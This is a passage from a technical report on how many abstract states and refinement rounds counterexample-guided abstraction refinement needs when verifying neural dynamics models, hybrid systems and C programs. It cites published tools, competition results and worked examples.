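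Each time the margin halves, targeted splitting needs one more cell, while the number of cells in a uniform grid doubles. If the bad states begin at $-10^{-9}$, targeted splitting needs 32 cells and a uniform grid needs billions.

A loop that always halves the widest cell on the counterexample path, the rule that guarantees termination, would also split some cells above 0. But it would still need far fewer cells than the uniform grid when the margin is small.

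In higher dimensions, the saving depends on the shape of the region that needs small cells. In the four-dimensional cube, cells of width $2^{-14}$ are fine enough for the case $L = 2$ and $T = 10$ above. If only one corner needs cells this small, the loop can split the corner box into 16 pieces and then repeatedly split the new corner box, which gives 211 cells after 14 rounds. If an entire wall of the cube needs them, there are at least $2^{42}$ cells, or about four trillion. The full uniform grid has $2^{56}$ cells.

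The saving disappears when runs spread over the whole domain and every part of it needs small cells. The tent-shaped network from earlier, $N(x) = 2x - 4\max(0, x - 1/2)$, spreads an initial interval of width 0.001 over all of $[0,1]$ within a dozen steps. If one variable of a larger model behaves like this and the margin in the other variables is narrow everywhere, counterexamples can pass through every part of the domain, and the loop then refines to the uniform grid. If it splits one cell per round, reaching 160,000 cells from a single cell takes 159,999 rounds, each with its own search and validation.

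Targeted splitting also takes longer per cell, even when it works. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes current algorithms as building either small abstractions slowly or large ones quickly. A uniform grid suits parallel hardware because a program can compute each cell's successors independently. A refinement loop has to finish each round before starting the next, because the results determine which cells to split.

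### Finite machines from recurrent networks

Researchers who study recurrent networks have encountered the same growth. A recurrent network updates an internal state as it reads each input, so for a fixed input it has the form $x_{k+1} = N(x_k)$. Researchers try to extract a finite automaton from such a network to understand what it has learned.

The oldest method, described in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), divides the network's internal state space into equal cells and searches outwards from the starting state, keeping the cells that it reaches. The number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of internal variables. Researchers find the right resolution by trial because they know no way to calculate it. A grid that is too coarse merges states that the network treats differently.

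A finer grid doesn't always give a more accurate answer. Kolen (1993), in *Fool's Gold*, argues that sensitivity to initial conditions, combined with discrete measurements, can make these methods return illusory finite machines.

The tent-shaped network shows how this can happen. Suppose an observer sees only whether the state is in the left or the right half of $[0,1]$. With eight cells of width 1/8, the current cell determines the current observation and the next two. For example, a run that starts in $[1/8, 1/4]$ gives left, left, right. But this cell maps onto two cells, $[1/4, 3/8]$ and $[3/8, 1/2]$, and an extraction method that follows one sample point from each cell records only one of the two transitions. The resulting machine looks complete and predicts three observations correctly, but may get the fourth wrong. With 16 cells it is reliable for four observations, and with 32 for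 five. Each further observation doubles the number of states, as the grid formula suggests for $L = 2$, so no finite machine of this kind is reliable for every number of observations.

A sound abstraction would keep both arrows. It would never give a wrong prediction, but it would soon stop ruling anything out, because every cell would be reachable from every other cell.

The number of abstract states grows much less for some trained networks. Manolios and Fanelli (1994), in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, observed that networks can become true finite automata after long enough training, because the dynamics pull the internal state towards attractors and small differences fade instead of growing. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) reports that policies for Atari games needed surprisingly few memory states.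 The method trains extra networks to turn the policy's continuous memory and observations into binary codes, then inserts these networks into the policy. On two tasks where the correct finite-state machine was known, the method recovered it accurately.

These results suggest that a trained network may need far fewer states than a grid over its whole state space would have. They don't prove safety, however, because the extracted machines are only nearly equivalent to the original policies, and one missing transition is enough to hide a path to a bad state.

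### Regions that the network itself creates

The activation regions of ReLU networks are another source of growth. A method that computes exact successor sets must treat each region separately, and a network with $H$ neurons can have up to $2^H$ of them. A grid-based method can ignore the regions, but it must then use looser enclosures wherever a cell overlaps several of them.

With few state variables, $2^H$ can greatly exceed the true maximum. Each neuron in a single hidden layer is active on one side of a flat boundary and inactive on the other. $H$ such boundaries divide $d$-dimensional space into at most

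$$\binom{H}{0} + \binom{H}{1} + \dots + \binom{H}{d}$$

regions. For 100 neurons and four variables this is 4,087,976, while $2^{100}$ is about $10^{30}$.

The number of regions can multiply with each step. Within one region the network is affine, so it maps that region to one flat-sided piece of the state space, which the region boundaries may cut again in the next step. If one step has at most $R$ regions, $T$ steps have at most $R^T$. For the network with 100 neurons, ten steps give an upper limit of about $10^{66}$. Few networks are likely to come close to their upper limit, but the tent-shaped network reaches its limit exactly.

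Contraction can stop this growth too. Suppose a network halves distances on the unit cube, and all its runs converge to a point inside an activation region, 0.1 from the region's edge. After four steps every run is within 1/16 of that point, so it stays in that region from then on. A thousand steps therefore produce the same number of pieces as four.

In a neural ODE, the regions become the modes of a hybrid automaton. Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate (2023) explain the translation for ReLU networks in *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction*. Each pattern of active and inactive neurons defines a polyhedron in which the system follows one affine differential equation. The system switches modes when it crosses into another polyhedron. The number of modes doesn't depend on how long the system runs, but a set of states can split into several parts when it crosses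 a boundary, and the verifier must then follow each part separately.

Edwards and colleagues use this structure by training a small network to imitate a complicated system. A solver then certifies that the two differ by at most a given amount in the region of interest. The abstraction is the small network plus a disturbance that covers the difference. Training sets the boundaries of the partition, whereas earlier methods usually fixed them in advance, often as a grid, which the paper says can limit how far those methods scale.

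Edwards and colleagues apply this to complex neural ODEs as well, so an engineer could replace a large dynamics model with a smaller one before verification. A network with ten ReLU neurons has at most 1,024 regions. But a smaller network usually approximates the original less closely, so it needs a larger disturbance. If the disturbance exceeds the original model's robustness margin, the safety proof may fail even though the model is safe. They also try sigmoid networks, which create no regions but require the verifier to solve nonlinear equations.

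### What each new state costs

Each new abstract state adds arrows to compute. If a cell has width $h$, its image is at most $Lh$ wide along each axis. For $L = 2$, the image can overlap three intervals on each axis, or 81 cells in four dimensions. For $L = 0.5$, it can overlap two intervals on each axis, or 16 cells, so the 160,000-cell grid has at most about 2.6 million arrows. An ordinary computer can search that many easily.

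The larger grids are too large to compute even if each computation is quick. At a million successor boxes per second, the 160,000 cells take about a sixth of a second, and the $1.1 \times 10^{16}$ cells for $L = 2$ take almost 350 years. Storing one bit for each of these cells would take about 1.4 petabytes.

When a refinement loop splits a cell, the program must compute successors for both halves and retest every arrow that entered the old cell to see which of the halves it reaches. $L$ limits the number of arrows that leave a cell but not the number that enter it. If a network sends the whole state space to a single point, every cell has an arrow to the cell containing that point, and splitting that cell means retesting all of those arrows.

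The time each test takes depends on the method. Passing a box through the network layer by layer takes little more work than evaluating the network, but the resulting box may be much too large and add spurious arrows. Testing an arrow exactly requires solving the one-application question, which is NP-complete.

If the controller isn't fixed, each cell also needs a separate successor set for every possible action. Samari and colleagues point out that the computation grows exponentially with the number of input variables as well as state variables.

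### Storing less about each cell

When the next state is random, an abstraction has to store transition probabilities instead of just listing the possible transitions. Storage can then grow with the square of the number of cells, because each pair of cells needs its own probability bounds. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) reduces this storage by treating each coordinate separately.

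They divide each of $d$ axes into $k$ intervals and construct the abstraction from sampled transitions of a system whose equations are unknown. An ordinary abstraction stores a lower and an upper probability for every combination of starting cell, action and destination cell. The factored one stores, for each starting cell and action, the probability that each coordinate lands in each of its intervals. With $A$ actions, the number of stored values falls from

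$$2k^{2d}A \quad\text{to}\quad 2dk^{d+1}A$$

Their largest example is a robot that moves in a plane, with two positions, two velocities and nine actions. Dividing each axis into 30 intervals gives 810,000 cells. By the formulas, factoring reduces about $1.2 \times 10^{13}$ stored values to $1.7 \times 10^9$, a factor of 6,750. Measured memory use fell by less, from 80.2 GB to 3.4 GB, because both programs store their models in sparse form. The problem could still be solved on a personal computer with 18 GB of memory, where the ordinary method ran out. With 25,000 samples for each pair of cell and action, the construction took about 2 hours and 17 minutes and gave a certified probability of at least 86.8% that the robot reaches its goal.

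The method requires independent noise across coordinates and known limits on how sharply each coordinate can respond to changes in the state and action. More importantly, factoring shrinks the record for each cell but still leaves $k^d$ cells, a number that grows exponentially with the dimension.

For a neural dynamics model without noise, a program can already get much of this saving by enclosing each successor set in a box and storing only the first and last interval that the box touches on each axis. This takes $2d$ numbers per cell, or eight in four dimensions, however many cells the box overlaps.

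Splitting the system itself would save more. In the robot example, motion along one axis doesn't affect motion along the other, so two separate abstractions of 900 cells each could describe the dynamics. The goal still links them, because the robot must be in the target range on both axes at once. Nazeri and colleagues leave to future work the use of cases where a coordinate depends on only some of the others. A fully connected network usually makes every output depend on every input, so a trained model would need an architecture that keeps groups of variables separate.

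### High-dimensional world models

A learned world model often works on a latent state, a list of numbers into which a network compresses camera images or other observations. This list usually has many more than four numbers. With 32 numbers, a margin of 0.1 and a network that halves distances, the formula gives $20^{32}$, or about $4 \times 10^{41}$ cells. Dividing each axis into only two intervals would still give 4.3 billion cells.

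Even if the program stores only the cells that runs can reach, a fixed grid can produce too many abstract states. A very small box can cross a cell boundary in all 32 coordinates at once and so touch $2^{32}$ cells. One successor set may therefore produce billions of abstract states, even if the true runs occupy a tiny part of the space. Cells that follow the shape of the reachable set avoid this particular problem, but the program then has to find good shapes.

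Barrier certificates avoid cells. A barrier certificate is a function of the state that is low on the initial states, high on the bad ones, and never increases along a run. Samari and colleagues describe such certificates as a response to the exponential growth of grids. If no certificate is found, safety remains undecided.

In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) considers explicit finite models and exhaustive exploration impractical for open-ended environments. Delgrange proposes that agents learn an abstraction together with the world model and keep measuring how far the two differ from the real environment. The paper is a research agenda, and it notes that current estimates of this error are conservative and often assume that the data don't change or that the agent has explored every state.

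Its example is a warehouse delivery robot that discovers a shortcut it has rarely used. The learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never seen the forklifts that drive there. A small learned abstraction can therefore be accurate everywhere the robot has been and still miss the path to a collision.

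## How many rounds do refinement loops take on software?

A refinement loop on a five-line program can finish after one round or run forever, depending on which conditions it adds. Software is a fair comparison for neural dynamics models because reachability is undecidable for programs too (Somorjai, Dobos-Kovács et al., 2024, *Bottoms Up for CHCs*). Researchers have also had far longer to tune the loop on C programs than on networks.

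### Conditions instead of cells

Most refinement loops for software use predicate abstraction. An abstract state consists of a program location and the truth values of a list of conditions, called predicates, such as "the lock is held" or "x = y". Adding a predicate to the list splits abstract states in two, as cutting a cell does for continuous systems.

Take a well-known kind of example, a program that must never take a lock it already holds or release one it doesn't hold:

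```c
do {
    lock();
    seen = count;
    if (request_waiting()) {
        unlock();
        count = count + 1;
    }
} while (count != seen);
unlock();
```

If `count` and `seen` are 32-bit integers, they have about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ combinations of values. The refinement loop starts with one condition, "the lock is held". Its search returns a path on which the program takes the lock, finds no request waiting, goes back to the top and takes the lock again. This path is spurious because `count` and `seen` are equal when the program compares them.

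Refinement adds the condition `count = seen`, which leaves only two possible combinations at the comparison. Either the program holds the lock and the numbers are equal, so it leaves the loop and releases the lock, or the lock is free and the numbers differ, so it repeats the loop and takes the lock. The proof is complete after one spurious counterexample.

To find the condition `count = seen` automatically, a tool usually uses interpolation. It writes the infeasible path as a list of formulas and cuts the list in two. An interpolant is a formula that follows from the part before the cut, contradicts the part after it, and mentions only variables that both parts share. Here the part before the cut makes `seen` equal to `count` and the part after it requires them to differ, so `count = seen` is an interpolant. William Craig proved that an interpolant always exists in first-order logic. By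 cutting the path at every step, the tool gets a condition for each location along it.

An interpolant may cover many more states than the path reaches. This is an advantage over the splitting rule that diverged on the halving map, which cut off exactly the reachable part of a cell. But a path can have many interpolants, and some don't help with the rest of the program. If `count` starts at 0, "`count = 0` and `seen = 0`" is also an interpolant for the path above. It refutes that path, but after one request both variables are 1, so the refinement loop gets a new spurious counterexample.

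### What counts as a round

Software tools do different amounts of work per round, so their round counts are not directly comparable.

SLAM, the Microsoft tool behind the Static Driver Verifier for Windows drivers, adds new conditions and rebuilds its abstraction after each spurious counterexample. An early version used a theorem prover that sacrificed precision for speed. As a result, a round could add conditions that refuted a path, rebuild the abstraction, and still find the same path because the prover had failed to derive the consequence that ruled it out. SLAM's developers called this state "No Difference Found" and dealt with it by refining the approximate transitions as well as the list of conditions.

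BLAST, a model checker for C programs, keeps one model and refines it from the point where the counterexample fails, a method that Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues introduced in *Lazy Abstraction*. Different parts of the model can then use different conditions, and a round may redo only a small part of the search. Like other refinement loops, BLAST may never terminate, as Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues (2007) note in *The software model checker BLAST*.

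Ultimate Automizer uses a scheme from *Refinement of Trace Abstraction* (Heizmann, Hoenicke and Podelski, 2009). Its abstraction is a set of possible sequences of instructions. In each round, it takes the proof that one sequence is infeasible and builds a finite automaton that recognises other sequences infeasible for the same reason. In the lock program, for example, one automaton can cover every sequence in which `seen = count` comes before the test `count != seen` and neither variable changes in between, so a single round can remove infinitely many sequences.

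Tools also differ in how much of the program they process at once. BLAST computes an abstract successor for every edge of the program's control-flow graph and builds a tree of paths. A program with 15 `if` statements in a row, each of which may take a different lock, has $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ paths, and the tree can need a branch for each. *Software Model Checking via Large Block Encoding* (2009) attributes serious performance problems in such tools to this growth. It proposes summarising a whole section of the graph in a single edge, so the solver gets a few large problems instead of many small ones.

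Coarser approximation shortens each round, because the tool computes successors more quickly, but it produces more spurious counterexamples and so more rounds. The order of the counterexamples can also affect how many conditions the tool adds. Suppose either condition $p$ or condition $q$ would refute the first counterexample, and the tool adds $p$. If only $q$ refutes the second, the tool ends up with both, although $q$ alone would have been enough. Each unnecessary condition can double the number of abstract states at a location.

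### A program on which the loop never stops

*A Practical and Complete Approach to Predicate Refinement* (Jhala and McMillan, 2006) gives a short program on which typical refinement diverges. The program copies two integers $i$ and $j$ into $x$ and $y$, then subtracts 1 from both $x$ and $y$ until $x$ is 0. At the end, if $i = j$, then $y$ must be 0.

The program is safe because $x$ and $y$ fall together. If $i = j$, they start equal and stay equal, so $y$ is 0 when $x$ is. The invariant is

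$$i = j \;\Rightarrow\; x = y$$

and the conditions $i = j$, $x = 0$ and $x = y$ are enough for the proof.

Suppose the tool finds its conditions by working backwards from the final check along each counterexample. The first counterexample skips the loop entirely, which requires $i = 0$, and gives conditions that compare the variables with 0. The second goes round once. For $y$ to be 0 after the subtraction it must have been 1 before, so the tool adds comparisons with 1. The next path gives comparisons with 2, and so on:

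| Round | Passes through the loop | New conditions | Total conditions | Possible combinations at one location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $i=j$, and $x, y, i, j$ each compared with 0 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 | 1 | $x, y, i, j$ each compared with 1 | 9 | 90 |
| 3 | 2 | $x, y, i, j$ each compared with 2 | 13 | 272 |
| 10 | 9 | $x, y, i, j$ each compared with 9 | 41 | 14,762 |

The last column counts the consistent combinations of truth values. After $n$ rounds the tool can tell apart $n+1$ cases for each of four variables, so the count grows roughly as $(n+1)^4$. This is the grid of the previous section, with one cell for each small integer and one for everything else. The three conditions of the real proof allow at most eight combinations.

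Interpolation doesn't remove the problem. It can return $x = i - 1$ and $y = j - 1$ for the path that goes round the loop once, then $x = i - 2$ and $y = j - 2$ for the next path. *Relaxed Stratification* (Terauchi and Unno, 2015) describes another program, in which a counter $z$ records how far $y$ has moved away from $x$. Refinement can correctly refute the first counterexample with either "if $a = b$ then $y = x + z$" or "if $a = b$ then $y = x + 1$". The first predicate lets refinement finish in the next round, but after the second, later rounds may produce $x + 2$, then $x + 3$, and so on forever.

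As with hybrid automata, tools that explore paths fairly can usually find the violation in an unsafe program eventually, but most are not guaranteed to finish on a safe one, even when a proof exists (Terauchi and Unno).

### Forcing the loop to generalise

To remedy this, Jhala and McMillan restrict interpolation to formulas from a series of finite languages, each containing the one before. The first, $L_0$, might allow only the constant 0, and the next might allow constants up to 1 in absolute value. The tool looks for interpolants in the current language and moves to a larger one only when a counterexample has no interpolant there.

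In the program above, $L_0$ excludes the predicate $x = i - 1$, which contains the constant 1. The tool instead refutes the one-pass path with $i = j \Rightarrow x = y$ and completes the proof using only predicates in $L_0$.

This procedure terminates whenever some finite set of conditions proves the program safe:

1. Those conditions all belong to some language $L_m$.
2. They refute every path to a bad state, so every counterexample has an interpolant in $L_m$, and the tool never has to move beyond it.
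3. Each round either adds a new condition from the current language or moves to a larger language. Each language is finite, so the tool can do this only finitely often before it reaches a proof.

An earlier guarantee covered only proofs whose conditions come from working backwards through the program, which never produces the condition $x = y$. Jhala and McMillan's guarantee covers every proof that combines conditions with "and", "or" and "not". On safe programs that have no such proof, the tool enlarges its language forever.

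As stated, the guarantee requires the tool to determine exactly whether a counterexample has an interpolant in the current language, which Terauchi and Unno call prohibitive for linear arithmetic over the real numbers. They show that the guarantee still holds if the tool may return conditions from a somewhat larger finite language, as long as it gives up on a counterexample only when no refutation exists in the smaller one. Their prototype achieved the same guarantee with little overhead.

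Listing every candidate is impractical here, as it was for polyhedral invariants, because the computation needed for predicate abstraction grows at least exponentially with the number of conditions. A usable method has to find a small set of conditions.

### A bound on the number of rounds

Many tools prefer small refutations of each counterexample, which works well in practice. A theorem partly explains why. Suppose a program has a safety proof, and let $s$ be the size of its smallest one, measured, for example, by the number of symbols in its conditions. That proof covers every path, so it refutes every spurious counterexample, and the smallest refutation of any spurious counterexample is no larger than $s$.

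If refinement always returns a smallest refutation, it never adds a set of more than $s$ conditions and never adds the same set twice. With $c$ symbols there are only about $c^s$ such sets, so the loop finishes within about $c^s$ rounds. If the refutations are only within a polynomial $f$ of the smallest size, the bound is $c^{f(s)}$.

The bound is far too large to be a useful prediction. With 10 symbols and a proof of length 7, it allows ten million rounds, which would take nearly four months at one round per second.

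For a common type of predicate abstraction, the number of rounds on programs made of ordinary `while` loops is polynomial in $s$, which is a better bound. This assumes that size means the length of the formulas and that each counterexample goes round every loop the same number of times. Suppose a refutation uses $m$ conditions and the counterexample goes round a loop many more than $m$ times. Two passes must then have the same condition as their label. The labels can repeat from the second of these passes onward, so joining them with "or" gives an invariant for any number of passes. One sufficiently long counterexample is therefore enough to prove the loop safe.

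In Jhala and McMillan's program, using constants to refute a path takes a new condition for each pass through a loop, while the invariant $i = j \Rightarrow x = y$ has a fixed length. A refinement loop that prefers small refutations must therefore switch to the invariant once the paths are long enough.

The theorem assumes that a proof exists and that the tool can find nearly smallest refutations, which may take a great deal of computation. It bounds the number of rounds but not the time each one takes. With an artificial measure of size, some programs need exponentially many rounds even when the counterexamples unroll their loops evenly.

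### How often the loop finishes

SV-COMP, an annual competition for software verifiers, measures solved tasks and computing time instead of refinement rounds. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) covers 36,402 tasks that involve checking whether a C program has a certain property. A tool gets 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per task. For many tasks, it must also supply evidence, such as an invariant or a path to the violation, and another program must confirm that evidence.

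The results for the highest-ranked tool in each category are:

| Category | Tasks | Highest-ranked tool | Solved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 4,145 | Symbiotic | 3,834 | 8% |
| Termination | 2,146 | PROTON | 1,780 | 17% |
| Integer overflow | 8,218 | UParalizer | 6,700 | 18% |
| Concurrency | 3,124 | Deagle | 2,513 | 20% |
| Reachability | 14,375 | CPAchecker | 8,053 | 44% |
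| Software systems | 4,394 | Mopsa | 1,920 | 56% |

Reachability is the category closest to the question in this report. CPAchecker, the top-ranked tool, left 6,322 of the category's tasks unsolved. It finished 365 of these with the right answer, but no other program confirmed its evidence. ESBMC-kind, which came second, gave 7,273 confirmed right answers and 2,456 unconfirmed ones. Even with both counted, it had no right answer for about a third of the tasks.

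CPAchecker used about 67 seconds of processor time on average for the reachability tasks it solved, against a limit of 900 seconds. This suggests that slightly raising the limit would not be nearly enough for many of the unsolved tasks, although the average may hide some solved tasks that took much longer.

These figures don't measure refinement alone. Beyer and Strejček list 24 techniques, and CPAchecker uses most of them, including refinement. Two older tools that no longer compete officially, VeriAbs and VeriAbsL, scored higher on reachability. Experiments with CPAchecker in *Sliced Path Prefixes* (2015) show that one infeasible path can allow many refinements, and that the choice among them significantly affects how many programs the tool verifies and how quickly.

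Ultimate Automizer won the overall ranking for C with 16,550 solved tasks, although CPAchecker solved 21,632. The scoring weights all categories equally, regardless of size, and Automizer did better on termination, concurrency and overflow. Automizer gave 3 wrong proofs and 7 false alarms, while CPAchecker gave no wrong proofs and 4 false alarms.

The competition probably makes the tools look somewhat better than they are, because teams can run them on the tasks repeatedly during a training phase and fix what goes wrong. The share of unsolved tasks may be higher on programs that nobody has tuned for. The result for software systems, which include Linux drivers and part of Intel's secure-computing software, also suggests this.

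### Why software suits the loop

Control flow gives the loop a good first abstraction. A program has finitely many locations, usually including the bad state, so the graph of locations already rules out many paths. The method in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* builds its first model from the control structures of the design under test. It worked on a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches and up to $2^{500}$ (about $10^{150}$) states.

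The form of the control flow can matter as much as the problem it encodes. Somorjai and colleagues translate sets of logical rules into programs so that a refinement loop can check them. Their tool solved more than twice as many problems when the translated program derived new facts from known ones as when it worked backwards from the goal. A neural dynamics model repeats a single step forever, so it provides no such structure for the refinement loop. Hybrid automata are in between, since their modes supplied the first abstraction of the car.

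Program text also contains many of the conditions that a proof needs. In the lock program, the missing condition was the negation of the `while` test. Jhala and McMillan's program contains the tests $x \ne 0$ and $i = j$, so the tool has to generate only $x = y$. They also observe that loop invariants rarely contain large constants, so it makes sense to try small ones first. The nearest thing to an `if` statement in a ReLU network is a neuron, which tests whether a weighted sum is positive. Training sets the weights, and there is no particular reason to expect a safety proof to need the boundaries they define.

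Many software properties depend on only a few variables. A driver may have thousands of variables, but whether it uses a lock correctly may depend on only the lock and two counters. The refinement loop can ignore the other variables until a counterexample shows that they matter. A fully connected network mixes all its inputs, so a condition on one or two state variables rarely constrains the next state enough to be useful on its own. A proof may need conditions that combine all the variables, and the number of possible conditions grows quickly with the number of variables and the precision of the coefficients.

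## How many rounds and states have hybrid and neural models needed?

In published runs, refinement loops on hybrid systems have finished in 1 to 46 rounds. These systems had at most six continuous variables, and most had simple dynamics. There is less data on neural models, because researchers report running times and model sizes but rarely the number of rounds.

### An adaptive cruise control

After the car beside the canal, Clarke and colleagues tried their loop on a harder model, an adaptive cruise controller for a car following another. The controller keeps a constant speed, but switches to keeping a safe distance when the gap falls below a threshold that depends on speed. These two behaviors and the car's four gears give eight modes for normal driving. A ninth mode represents a collision, which the loop has to prove unreachable. The three continuous variables are the gap, the relative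 speed and the speed of the following car. The equations are nonlinear, mainly because each gear limits the possible acceleration.

| Method | Counterexamples | Polyhedral computations | Final abstract states | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheckMate, an existing model checker for hybrid systems | – | – | – | 728 s |
| Refinement on whole paths | 46 | 11 | 29 | 495 s |
| Refinement on short fragments first | 10 | 1 | 15 | 43 s |

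The first abstraction, built in the same way as for the car, has ten abstract states, and each split adds one. Going by its final state count, the loop that worked on whole paths split 19 times, so at least 27 of its 46 rounds only deleted an arrow.

The loop that tried fragments first refuted five counterexamples without splitting any states, by showing that a single arrow was impossible. For example, a car in first gear that is already keeping its distance cannot hit the car ahead. The other five counterexamples required fragments of two arrows, such as switching to distance-keeping in third gear and then colliding. Each of these five led to one split, so the number of states grew from 10 to 15.

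Both loops proved the same property of the same system, yet one needed 4.6 times as many rounds. The number of rounds therefore depends as much on the refinement method as on the system. Clarke and colleagues also warn that when a system is safe, the loop has to rule out every remaining counterexample, which sometimes amounts to computing all the reachable states anyway.

### Abstractions with continuous motion

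The tool HARE grew out of refinement loops by Prabhakar and colleagues that use smaller hybrid automata as abstractions. By default, it starts with an abstraction that has no continuous variables and three modes, one initial, one unsafe, and one for everything else. In each round, HARE passes its current abstraction to the model checker HyTech.

They tested it on 18 problems, and it solved all of them in one to five rounds. These five show the range:

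| Problem | Original modes and variables | Final modes and variables | Rounds | HARE | HyTech alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One robot on a 15 × 15 grid | 225 and 2 | 5 and 1 | 4 | 2.13 s | 0.52 s |
| Two robots on a 14 × 14 grid | 38,416 and 4 | 72 and 4 | 5 | 7.12 s | 346.83 s |
| Air-traffic protocol, five aircraft | about 32,800 and 5 | 8,000 and 2 | 4 | 154 s | 190 s |
| Fischer's mutual-exclusion protocol, four processes | 256 and 6 | 144 and 4 | 4 | 50 s | 78 s |
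| Bouncing ball | 7 and 2 | 5 and 1 | 1 | 0.08 s | never finishes |

On the small problems, HARE takes longer than HyTech because it calls HyTech many times. HARE does better when several robots run side by side, because each added robot multiplies the number of combined modes. If HARE can simplify each robot separately, the savings multiply too.

In one family of grid problems, the final abstraction has six modes whether the grid has 100 squares or 225. Only a fixed number of squares can lead to the unsafe squares, and the refinement loop merges the rest.

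In the bouncing-ball model, the ball bounces faster and faster, so infinitely many bounces fit into a finite time and HyTech's search never ends. HARE finishes in a single round because it drops one of the two variables, and the remaining one is enough to prove safety.

All 18 problems are rectangular automata, for which HyTech can compute successor sets exactly.

### Adding directions instead of cells

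Another way to refine an abstraction is to improve the shapes that enclose the reachable states. A template polyhedron is a polyhedron whose faces can move in or out but may only point in directions from a fixed list, the template. Boxes and octagons are examples. If the list lacks a suitable direction, the polyhedron may touch a bad region that no run reaches.

In *Counterexample-guided Refinement of Template Polyhedra*, Bogomolov, Frehse and colleagues use spurious counterexamples to find the directions missing from a template. Their example has two variables, three safe modes and two bad ones. In the safe modes, $x$ grows at a rate of about 1, while $y$ grows at about 2, 1 and 1/2 respectively. With an octagonal template, the enclosures touch the entrances to both bad modes.

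The refinement for the first bad mode goes like this:

1. Find a half-plane that contains every state reachable in the starting mode.
2. Find another half-plane that contains everything reachable in the next mode from anywhere in the first half-plane, and that misses the entrance to the bad mode.
3. Add the directions in which these two half-planes face to the templates of their modes.

The new directions rule out every run that switches modes in this order, however long it stays in each. A second round does the same for the other bad mode and completes the proof. Bogomolov and colleagues show that, apart from some pathological cases, suitable half-planes exist for every spurious path in convex hybrid automata, and that convex optimisation can find them. In tests on Fischer's protocol, an Ethernet protocol and a cruise controller, their tool compared favourably with PHAVer, an established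 verifier. The method may still not terminate, because a system can have infinitely many switching sequences.

This method assumes that the limits on the rates of change in each mode do not depend on the current state, so it does not apply to neural ODEs. In *Space-time Interpolants*, Frehse, Giacobbe and Henzinger extend the idea to modes with affine differential equations, which a ReLU neural ODE has in each region. They divide time into intervals, enclose the states reachable during each interval in a template polyhedron, and refine both the intervals and the template.

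Their example is a spiral that moves outwards around the point (2, 2):

$$\dot x = 0.1x - y + 1.8, \qquad \dot y = x + 0.1y - 2.2$$

All runs start on a short line segment, and the bad region is a box around the centre of the spiral. The loop must show that no run ever enters the box. It encloses the segment in a polygon $P$, follows $P$ forward, and looks for a time at which the moved polygon lies inside $P$ again. After that time, runs from $P$ reach only states that have already been covered.

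With a fixed octagonal template, the loop avoids the box once the time intervals are 1/64 wide, but it never finds a time when the octagon fits inside an earlier one. The flow multiplies areas by $e^{0.2t}$, so any polygon has about 3.5 times its original area after one turn of the spiral. An octagon is bounded, so it can't fit inside itself after growing, however narrow the time intervals are.

When the loop may also choose new directions, it can use a polygon that is open on one side. It then completes the proof at time 6.25, after about 100 intervals of width 1/16. If it may also vary the width, the intervals average about 1/8 and the loop needs five directions. Whether the loop finishes or runs forever on this two-variable system therefore depends on which shapes it may use. The rotation of the plane was a more extreme case, because no finite set of polygons proves it safe.

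Many widely used tools for hybrid systems have no such loop. SpaceEx and Flow\* enclose the reachable states up to a time limit, at a precision the user sets. If an enclosure is too loose, the user changes the settings and runs the tool again, which is also a kind of refinement, but nobody counts those rounds. Frehse and colleagues judge that the available tools, including SpaceEx, which Frehse helped develop, typically work only on well-chosen examples.

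### Networks as abstractions

Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, introduced the use of a small trained network plus a disturbance as an abstraction, the method that Edwards and colleagues later extended. The original version replaces a known differential equation $\dot x = f(x)$ with

$$\dot x = N(x) + d, \qquad \lVert d\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

where $N$ is a ReLU network and $\varepsilon$ is a proven bound on its error in the region of interest. SpaceEx then analyses the resulting hybrid automaton.

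The error bound comes from a learn-and-check loop called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). A learner trains the network on sample points, then a solver searches the whole region for a point where the error exceeds $\varepsilon$. If the solver finds one, the learner adds that point and some neighbours to the samples and continues training. If the solver proves that no such point exists, the loop stops.

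They ran the method on six systems and compared it with Flow\*, which works on the original equations:

| System | Variables | Neurons per hidden layer | Modes | Total time | Flow\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 2 | 10, 16 | 8 | 215 s | 1.3 s |
| Steam governor | 3 | 12 | 29 | 219 s | 62 s |
| Exponential | 2 | 14, 14 | 12 | 308 s | error grows too large |
| Water tank | 1 | 12 | 6 | 49 s | not applicable |
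| Non-Lipschitz 1 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 19 s | not applicable |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | 2 | 12, 10 | 32 | 59 s | not applicable |

Flow\* fails on the last three systems because their equations contain roots, whose slope is infinite at zero. On the jet engine, Flow\* is about 165 times as fast as the neural method.

The number of modes stays far below the theoretical limits. The jet-engine network has 26 hidden neurons, which allow $2^{26}$ (about 67 million) patterns of active and inactive neurons, but only eight occur in the region of interest. The steam-governor network, with 12 neurons and three variables, could have up to 299 regions but has 29. One reason is that a neuron whose boundary lies outside the region of interest creates no extra mode.

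On the jet engine, the solver took 194 seconds to certify the error, compared with 19 seconds for training and 1.8 seconds for computing the reachable states. Abate and colleagues name two obstacles to larger models, the solver and SpaceEx's difficulty with many modes.

They also compare their networks with an older method that divides the region into equal triangles, or their counterparts in higher dimensions, and uses an affine function on each. For the jet engine, eight triangles give an error bound of 1.33, while networks with nine modes on average give 0.11. The older method needs 128 triangles to reach 0.083. On the three-variable steam governor, increasing the older method's pieces from 24 to 192 cuts its bound only from 3.58 to 0.89. The comparison somewhat favours the networks, because the older method computes its bound from a general formula while the solver checks each network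 directly. However, adding pieces always improves the older method, whereas a larger network may train badly.

### How many learn-and-check rounds could there be?

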